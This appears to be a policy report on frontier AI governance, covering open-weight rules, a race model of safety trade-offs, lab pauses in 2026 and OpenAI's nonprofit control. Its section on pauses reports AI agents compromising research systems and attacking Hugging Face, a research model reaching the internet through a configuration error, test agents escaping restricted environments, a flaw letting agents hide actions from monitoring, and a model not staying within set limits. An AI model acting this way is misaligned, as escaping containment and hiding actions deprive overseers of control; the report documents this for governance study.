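| Above 10²⁵ | Full documentation, model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | EUROPA, if it has 400 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens |

Apertus and Prelude already publish much more about their data than the Act requires, so the duties in the middle row add little work for them. EUROPA may be one of the first public projects to face the full duties. Like a private developer, it would have to assess and reduce serious risks before publishing. A public laboratory at the frontier should be doing this anyway, but it would need to budget for the staff.

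### American rules

The United States has no comparable law on releasing weights. Under President Joe Biden, the Commerce Department's NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring the risks of open models but not restricting them yet. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further by including a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*.

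In June 2026 Trump signed an order giving the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that under the planned framework for applying the order, developers of closed American models with leading hacking abilities would voluntarily submit them for testing, while American open-weight models would be exempt. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that officials might still review an open model if its abilities jumped, and that the White House did not intend to publish the framework.

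On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open models in its framework after all. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it includes them.

Exempting open models from testing makes sense if they are far weaker than closed ones. If they are equally capable, open models need testing more, because their developers cannot correct a fault after release as closed developers can. Under the August version, a nonprofit like Ai2 would not have to submit a model for testing, but it should seek a test if the model approached the frontier.

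A company might struggle to get the US government to assess its model. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the testing centre formerly called CAISI had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director, and that its staff were informally reporting to the White House. The centre had also stopped publishing research, although its assessment of GLM-5.3 had appeared in September.

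As of November, the US government had not restricted Chinese open-weight models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a proposal to make American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage use of the models without a ban. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that companies guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation could face sanctions.

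Disclosure would do a public developer little harm and might bring it users who wanted an alternative to Qwen or Kimi. Sanctions or an Entity List ban could do more harm, since university laboratories use the weights of Chinese models to study safeguards and build new models. A broad rule against distillation could also apply to a nonprofit that trains on another model's answers, so lawmakers would need to define unlawful distillation carefully.

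Congress is considering more direct support for American open models. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would require the Commerce Department to find and address barriers to their use, and to publish assessments of models from foreign adversaries. The bill passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, the first of several votes it needs to become law (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026).

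The bill defines a "qualified open model" as one that US persons developed and made available. Ai2's models would presumably qualify. Apertus and Prelude would not, although Switzerland and the EU are not adversaries of the United States and both projects publish more than most American companies. The summary on Evans's website mentions help with adoption but no money for training, which a public developer would need most.

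Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes another proposal, a bipartisan draft from June that would require safety plans, public risk assessments before each release and independent audits every six months. These duties would apply only to developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, carries forward the safety provisions. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the act's obligations would depend on what a system can do, and that as of September it was still waiting for a hearing.

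Under the June draft, a nonprofit could train a frontier model with a $2 billion government grant, give away the weights, and avoid all of these duties if the grant did not count as revenue. A revenue threshold spares small developers who could not afford an audit, but a well-funded public laboratory would not need that protection. Lawmakers could instead base the threshold on the model's abilities and pay for audits of nonprofits that cannot afford them.

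## What competition does to safety promises

Few laws specify when a frontier developer must stop, so much depends on developers' voluntary promises. Competition can make those promises hard to keep, even for people who mean them. A careful laboratory that expects a careless one to overtake it may decide that cutting some of its own safety work would do less harm than falling behind.

### A race between two teams

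*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this reasoning into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and only the first one counts. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

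The model also includes enmity, e, a measure of how much a team dislikes a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as there is no disaster, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader works at safety level s, the trailing team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. It has two options:

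- It can stay behind. The leader's AI works with probability s, so this is worth (1 − e)s to the trailing team.
- It can undercut the leader and win, which is worth slightly less than s − Δ.

The trailing team has no reason to undercut as long as (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses:

s = min(1, Δ/e)

If full precautions would delay a team by a year, a lead of 0.2 is about ten weeks. With that lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Raising the enmity to 1 lowers the safety level to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent. In both cases the leader would rather take every precaution, but if it did, the other team would overtake it.

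### What an open entrant changes

A public laboratory at the frontier would add a team to the race. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the average danger when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. If that maximum is 1, so that the largest possible lead just pays for full precautions, and n teams all know one another's capabilities, their result becomes:

chance of disaster = 1 − [1 − (1 − e)ⁿ⁺¹] ÷ [e(n + 1)]

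| Enmity | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 53% | 67% |

When enmity between the teams is at its maximum of 1, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 75 percent. To cancel that increase, enmity among all three would have to fall to about 0.75. A public laboratory might help to lower enmity, because losing the race matters less if everyone will be able to use the winning system.

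The formula assumes that all teams dislike one another equally, but a public laboratory might not mind if someone else won. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement but do not work it out. One way to do so is to apply the same inequality to each trailing team in turn. Suppose a company is 0.2 behind the leader and has an enmity of 0.8. The leader can then maintain a safety level of 0.25 (0.2 ÷ 0.8) without being undercut. If a public laboratory enters only 0.1 behind the leader but with an enmity of 0.1, it would not undercut even a leader that took every precaution, since 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1. The leader's safety level therefore stays at 0.25.

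But if the laboratory publishes its weights, data and code, the company can build on them and narrow its gap to 0.1. The leader's safety level then drops to 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.13. The laboratory's goodwill doesn't restrain the people who download its work. To bring the leader's safety level back to 0.25, the release would also have to halve the company's enmity to 0.4.

This concern applies mainly to releases close to the frontier. A leading company can learn little about how to beat its rivals from a model like Apertus, which was roughly two years behind the frontier when it came out.

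In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) distinguishes the kinds of openness that make a race closer from those that do not. He thinks sharing safety methods and goals is probably good in both the short and long term. Sharing source code, scientific results and perhaps information about capabilities could bring competitors so close together that no team could win while using a safety method that slowed it down. He still expects openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. His judgment of the long term depends partly on whether one cares mainly about people alive today or equally about future generations.

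Openness about capabilities also raises the danger in the race model. With two teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 67 percent when everyone knows how capable each team is, and 50 percent when no team knows even its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 42 percent when everyone knows and zero when no one does. A team that doesn't know it is slightly behind cannot tell how much safety it would have to give up to win. This creates a problem for a public developer that wants to publish its test results, because a hacking test measures both a danger and a capability, so publishing the result reveals both. But developers already publish scores constantly, so one laboratory would achieve little by withholding its own.

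### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that safety only holds a developer back. Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that a system may have to be safe in some respects to work well at all. For example, an AI agent that deletes its customer's files is both dangerous and hard to sell, so competition pushes developers to take precautions of this kind. Another reader wanted to add a government regulator to the model, since it could punish a team for neglecting safety.

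The model also covers only one race, with no warnings before it ends. Real developers release one AI system after another, and the leading systems lose their value within months. A company that loses one round can try again, which should make it less desperate. Small accidents along the way can also frighten everyone into being more careful. But a company that cannot pay for the next round may be more desperate than any competitor in the model.

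Anthropic's founders adopted a strategy that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a "race to the top". For example, when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that the strategy works best for the leading company, whose progress also speeds up everyone else.

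Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting. Companies would plausibly copy a practice that attracts staff and requires little sacrifice, but it is much less clear that they would copy one that delayed them by several months. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei offers little argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

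### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on regular risk reports and published plans for safety work.

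The change fits the race model closely. The old pledge set a minimum level of safety regardless of what competitors did, while the new policy makes a pause depend on the lead, Δ. Amodei still defends the reasoning behind it. In his November essay he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

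Whether a leader does any good by restraining itself depends on who is behind it. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a leader that binds itself in advance, but the outcome can be worked out from their numbers. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.4. If it had bound itself to a level of 1, the trailing team could win at just under 0.8 and would have no reason to go lower. The careful team would lose, but the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to about 20 percent.

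If a third team is 0.1 behind the second, the second team has to worry about it once the leader has held itself back, and can maintain a safety level of only 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. The chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Anthropic's argument for dropping the pledge is therefore strongest if several less careful companies are close together behind it, and weakest if it has one main rival that is willing to slow down too.

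Critics doubt that a conditional promise restrains anyone. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recalls that in June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, and calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept". The February policy has a similar weakness, because Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training or releases several times in the months after that policy change, so the newsletter Transformer's headline about it, *The end of voluntary pauses*, was premature.

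### Pauses that followed an incident

These are the main cases of restraint at the two companies in 2026.

| What the company did | What led to it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held back Mythos | Decision in advance, because of its hacking ability | February to June |
| OpenAI paused part of its training | The attack on Hugging Face and early tests of Astra | Two weeks, longer for its largest run |
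| Anthropic paused some riskier training | Followed incidents in its own tests | Several weeks in summer |
| OpenAI paused training of its strongest models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days, from 20 September |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Planned October release cancelled |
| Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run | Decision in advance | At least six weeks, from November |

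On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In August, it paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release while it tightened security and monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the pause to both the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. The pause was therefore partly a response to harm that had happened and partly a precaution.

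OpenAI said in August that its largest planned training run would stay on hold while it ran smaller experiments and gathered evidence that the models behaved as intended. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it restarted the run on 28 August. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September. In a separate post that month, OpenAI promised to slow or stop whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable risk, and gave the summer pause as an example of keeping that promise. It acknowledged that the pause had not stopped all research.

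Within weeks of the previous incident, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some of them escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and restarted training on 1 October.

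The pause led to repairs, including some to other people's software, such as Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. But outsiders have not confirmed that OpenAI's own systems are now secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

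In his first essay on pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged similar but less serious incidents at Anthropic. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside hacking tests of its models and had paused reinforcement learning in its riskier environments for several weeks.

A pause after an incident is weak evidence that a developer will sacrifice its competitive position for safety. Even a purely selfish company might stop for 11 days, because another break-in could bring lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because it was prompted by a test. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a September 2026 article by Reuters, says that the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set for its work. The company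 gave up the October release and whatever sales it would have brought, though it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. It has since developed GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI has tested.

### Restraint chosen in advance

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted better protection for the weights and more confidence in how the new model would behave, and that no incident caused the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

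By those figures, six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, and between 12 and 23 percent of the lead over Chinese developers. OpenAI's 11 days in September would use up about 12 percent of a three-month lead. If the delay is what Amodei says it is, Anthropic lost more time to it than OpenAI lost to its second pause, and nothing forced Anthropic to delay.

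Some of the work done in those weeks also requires many staff. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following. The company says it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, but smaller experiments have continued, so it will make up part of the lost time.

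Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or can check the new one. But in its October IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that it had postponed a pretraining run "for more than a month". Because a false statement there could lead to legal trouble, Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did delay something. Anthropic also warned in the filing that safety measures might slow it relative to competitors.

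So far Anthropic's customers and investors have hardly noticed the delay. The company released Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Its share price rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay was announced, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought. A postponed training run affects products in 2027, and the harm to the business may appear only then.

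Anthropic probably lost more by delaying Mythos earlier in the year. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei estimated that the company had given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. This estimate also comes from the company itself.

Not all competitors waited. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. As the model predicts, a company in that position can hold back only until its lead runs out.

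### Slowing down together

If each developer cuts corners because it fears the others, they could all gain by agreeing to slow down. The phrase "pacing the frontier", in use by August 2026, comes from an open letter by employees of frontier laboratories. That month, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the lull after the Hugging Face attack to a motor race under a safety car, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do this.

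Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks the calls in 2023 for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

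*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday 12 September.

Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that they would have desks, passes and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive details but could not remove findings for being unfavourable. Infobae calls this a serious measure but points out that letting outsiders watch is not the same as slowing down. Any real slowdown still depended on others, including American officials, who would have to exempt the companies from competition law so that they could agree on limits. By November the evaluators had started work, and the pretraining delay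 had partly answered Infobae's objection.

In his second essay, Amodei asked Congress to make such restraint compulsory. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next, and to keep AI from improving itself faster than they can follow. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the period. Because the delay would apply to every developer, it would not change their leads over one another, and none would have to fear losing ground to domestic competitors by obeying it.

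Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, replied that Amodei discussed controlling AI at length but said nothing about controlling the officials who could stop it. He expects the leading companies to write the rules and shut others out. His concern matters for a public laboratory too, since it would have to obey the same rules.

### The White House accord

The nearest thing to a joint promise is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies signed with President Trump at the end of September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (called SpaceX in later White House statements). The White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

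Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It should also announce how it will introduce controls that keep models out of systems they have no business in.
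- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and an independent committee of its board should aim to have met to review compliance.

In early December, it was too soon to tell whether the companies had kept their word. The accord calls for them to set up checks but doesn't commit them to a slower pace, so they should be able to keep it without losing much of their lead.

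The value of those checks will depend on the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the question of who audits the auditors a "giant loophole" in the accord. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would profit from stricter requirements, but an auditor that a company chooses and pays does have a reason to keep its client happy. Anthropic's evaluators can at least publish findings that the company dislikes.

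### Would rival governments do better?

In the race model, the leader's safety depends on its lead and on its rivals' enmity, so public ownership matters only if it changes one of these. Two governments that see each other as military threats may have more enmity than two companies competing for customers. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states developing advanced AI first is an example. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), he would slow American companies only as far as their lead over China permits, which gives him a further reason to favour chip controls.

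Such restrictions could raise or lower the leader's safety level. If they increase the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and China's enmity stays at 0.5, the level rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If they also raise enmity to 0.9, the level falls from 0.4 to 0.33.

Governments have some advantages over companies. They can make rules for every developer in their territory. They also have more reason to fear a disaster, because a company's shareholders can lose only what they invested, while a government must deal with harm to the whole country. Governments can also sign treaties. Amodei compares a limit on self-improving AI to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles, and thinks it is barely possible. Inspectors would have a harder job than they had with missiles, since even Anthropic's shareholders cannot see when a pretraining run begins. So far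 the United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which does not limit either side's progress.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge, because fewer teams usually means less danger. An international public laboratory would reduce the number of teams if its members gave up their own frontier projects to join it. But a partnership of countries that could not reach the frontier separately would add a competitor. It could reduce the harm by publishing its safety methods and withholding methods that mainly make models more capable, as Bostrom's distinction suggests, although the laboratory would then be less open than its supporters wanted. Its governments would also have to resist treating second place as a national defeat, which is the attitude Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

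## Whether nonprofit control can hold

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because the pledge was only company policy. Founders who want a promise to last longer can write it into their organisation's legal structure, usually by setting up a nonprofit. OpenAI is the most important test of whether that works for frontier AI. It began as a nonprofit that promised openness, and a nonprofit still appoints its directors, but it now needs far more money than donors could give.

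### How a nonprofit binds itself

American law ties a nonprofit to its purpose in four main ways, and a need for billions of dollars can weaken each of them.

| Legal feature | How it protects the purpose | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| No owners | Nobody may take the profits | The nonprofit sets up a company underneath it and sells shares in that |
| Assets held for a stated purpose | A buyer must pay a fair price, and the money stays with the purpose | Nobody knows what control of a fast-growing company is worth |
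| A board that answers to the purpose | Directors can put it ahead of profit | Investors can refuse to provide more money, and staff can leave |
| A state attorney general | A public official can go to court for the people the nonprofit exists to help | The official has limited staff and information |

A nonprofit board has less control over a company when the staff own shares in it. A researcher with $2 million in shares would lose $600,000 if the board stopped a product and the company's value fell by 30 percent. A rival could then recruit the researcher by offering to make up the loss. The board can legally stop the product anyway, but it can't run a laboratory if the researchers leave.

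OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, so the state's attorney general represents its beneficiaries. Those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises OpenAI because it operates and holds charitable assets in the state.

An attorney general may have reasons to be lenient with a large employer. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI, credits the organisation with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year for the state's economy. Its first commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California. OpenAI clearly had something to bargain with, though this doesn't prove that the state was lenient.

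### OpenAI's promises, 2015 to 2019

In its founding announcement of December 2015, OpenAI promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It encouraged its researchers to publish their work and said it would share any patents with the world. Its certificate of incorporation stated that it would seek to open source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable", which left the decision to the board.

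OpenAI took a more guarded position in its Charter of April 2018, which said that its main duty was to humanity but that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. OpenAI also promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

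OpenAI later rewrote the certificate. By 2025, its stated purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, with no mention of open source. An attorney general can hold a nonprofit only to its current purpose, so the change greatly weakened the legal basis for requiring openness.

In 2019 OpenAI concluded that donations would not pay for the computers and staff it wanted, so it set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when the company's interests conflicted with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

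### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this without the investors' consent.

Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal in doubt. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

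The employees may have had reasons other than money, since many admired Altman and the board explained its decision badly. A law firm later found that the board had acted within its discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal. Whoever was right, the board could not enforce its decision when almost the entire staff and the company's largest investor opposed it.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

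In 2024 OpenAI proposed to convert its company into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, notes that OpenAI described the nonprofit's future work as charitable initiatives in fields such as health care, education and science.

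Investors had a direct interest in whether OpenAI restructured. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable work. By then the company had already dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. The Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

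The attorneys general had leverage that OpenAI's board lacked in 2023, because OpenAI needed them not to object and its employees could not get around them by threatening to resign.

### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI still converted its company into a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the Foundation received a stake of about 26 percent, worth $130 billion. Microsoft, employees and other investors got the rest.

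The restructuring also removed the caps on profits. As a simplified example of what the nonprofit gave up, suppose investors put in $10 billion, with returns capped at 20 times their investment. They could take at most $200 billion before the nonprofit received anything. The table compares this arrangement with a 26 percent share of everything the company pays out.

| Total the company pays out | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent |
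|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | $0 | $39 billion |
| $500 billion | $300 billion | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $520 billion |

In this example, the nonprofit is better off with the cap if the company pays out more than about $270 billion. The real terms would give a different figure, but the nonprofit would still do better with the cap if payouts were large enough. The Foundation gave up most of what it would have gained if the company became extraordinarily profitable, in return for a large fortune it could start spending sooner. The caps mattered most in the future OpenAI was founded to prepare for, in which one company's AI might earn a large part of the world's income.

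### What the attorneys general required

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring once OpenAI had accepted certain conditions. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) published a check of how well OpenAI was keeping each one. Its authors work for Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, two groups that consider the restructuring a loss for the public, so its favourable ratings are stronger evidence than its unfavourable ones.

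| Condition | Critics' assessment, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Compliant |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, never shareholders' profits | Potentially noncompliant |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt releases | Compliant |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, at no charge | Potentially noncompliant |
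| Within a year, a second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | Not yet named |
| The company reports publicly each year on its progress toward the mission | First report not yet published |
| California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or mission | No known breach |

The power to appoint directors comes with special shares called Class N. As long as the nonprofit holds them, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell most of the company's assets or create other shares that can vote on directors. The nonprofit's board can give up its Class N shares. California would get notice before the board agreed to weaken those rights, but the agreement gives the state no automatic veto, so the attorney general would have to persuade OpenAI to reconsider or go to court.

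Nearly all the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people run the company and supervise it. In September, the only exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The two directors OpenAI added in July joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A director in that position may vote for the mission every time, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because the two boards have little occasion to disagree in public.

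None of the conditions concerns publishing models, code or research. The attorneys general protected safety and the nonprofit's control, which were still part of OpenAI's purpose or structure, but not openness, which no longer was.

### What the safety committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee can make OpenAI reduce a risk before it releases a model, or can halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Kolter may attend all of the company's board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

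In May 2026 Kolter testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had resisted. This partly answers Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A delay of a few days would reveal little about whether the committee would stop an important product.

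The committee's power is clearest just before a release, but the model that attacked Hugging Face was still in testing. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server, OpenAI repaired it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, days before the attack. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

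California's agreement gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, including model development. That could cover dangerous tests as well as releases. But OpenAI has not published the contract that creates this right or explained which decisions it covers. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the critics found no public evidence that it has its own staff. So even if the committee has the authority to stop a dangerous test, it may not learn of the danger in time.

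### Why a growing fortune is not control

The Foundation's 26 percent was worth $130 billion because investors valued the whole company at about $500 billion. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, gives a later valuation of $852 billion. At that price, 26 percent would be worth about $222 billion, but the September report puts the stake at close to $200 billion. That implies a share of roughly 23 percent:

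200 ÷ 852 ≈ 23.5 percent

| | At restructuring | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $500 billion | $852 billion |
| Foundation's share | 26 percent | About 23 percent, by this estimate |
| Value of that share | $130 billion | Close to $200 billion |

The estimate is rough because both figures are rounded and may refer to different dates. The fall probably happened because OpenAI issued shares to new investors, which reduced everyone else's percentage.

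The Foundation thus became about $70 billion richer while owning less of the company. Neither change affected its power to appoint directors, which depends on the Class N shares. It would keep that power even if it owned only 5 percent of the company, but it would be just a minority investor if it lost those shares.

A large fortune could make the Foundation less willing to use its power. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by 5 percent, the Foundation would lose $10 billion on paper. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, so the loss would equal ten years of grants at that rate. The Foundation's directors might sincerely believe the money would do more good than the delay. The attorneys general tried to prevent this by forbidding the company's directors and the safety committee from considering shareholders' profits in safety decisions, but nobody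 can easily check what a director considered.

Contracts can also limit what the board can do. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until OpenAI is verified to have reached AGI, whichever comes first. New directors with a different view of the mission would still have to honour these agreements and earn or raise the money for the cloud services.

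OpenAI confidentially filed for a public share offering in June 2026 but later delayed it. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready to go public in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). The Class N shares should protect the nonprofit's control if the company goes public, because OpenAI cannot give new shareholders a vote on directors without the nonprofit's approval. OpenAI has not confirmed whether the safety committee's contractual rights would also stay the same.

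### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders and early donors, sued over its turn toward profit. He claimed that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust by misusing money given for a public purpose, and that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping.

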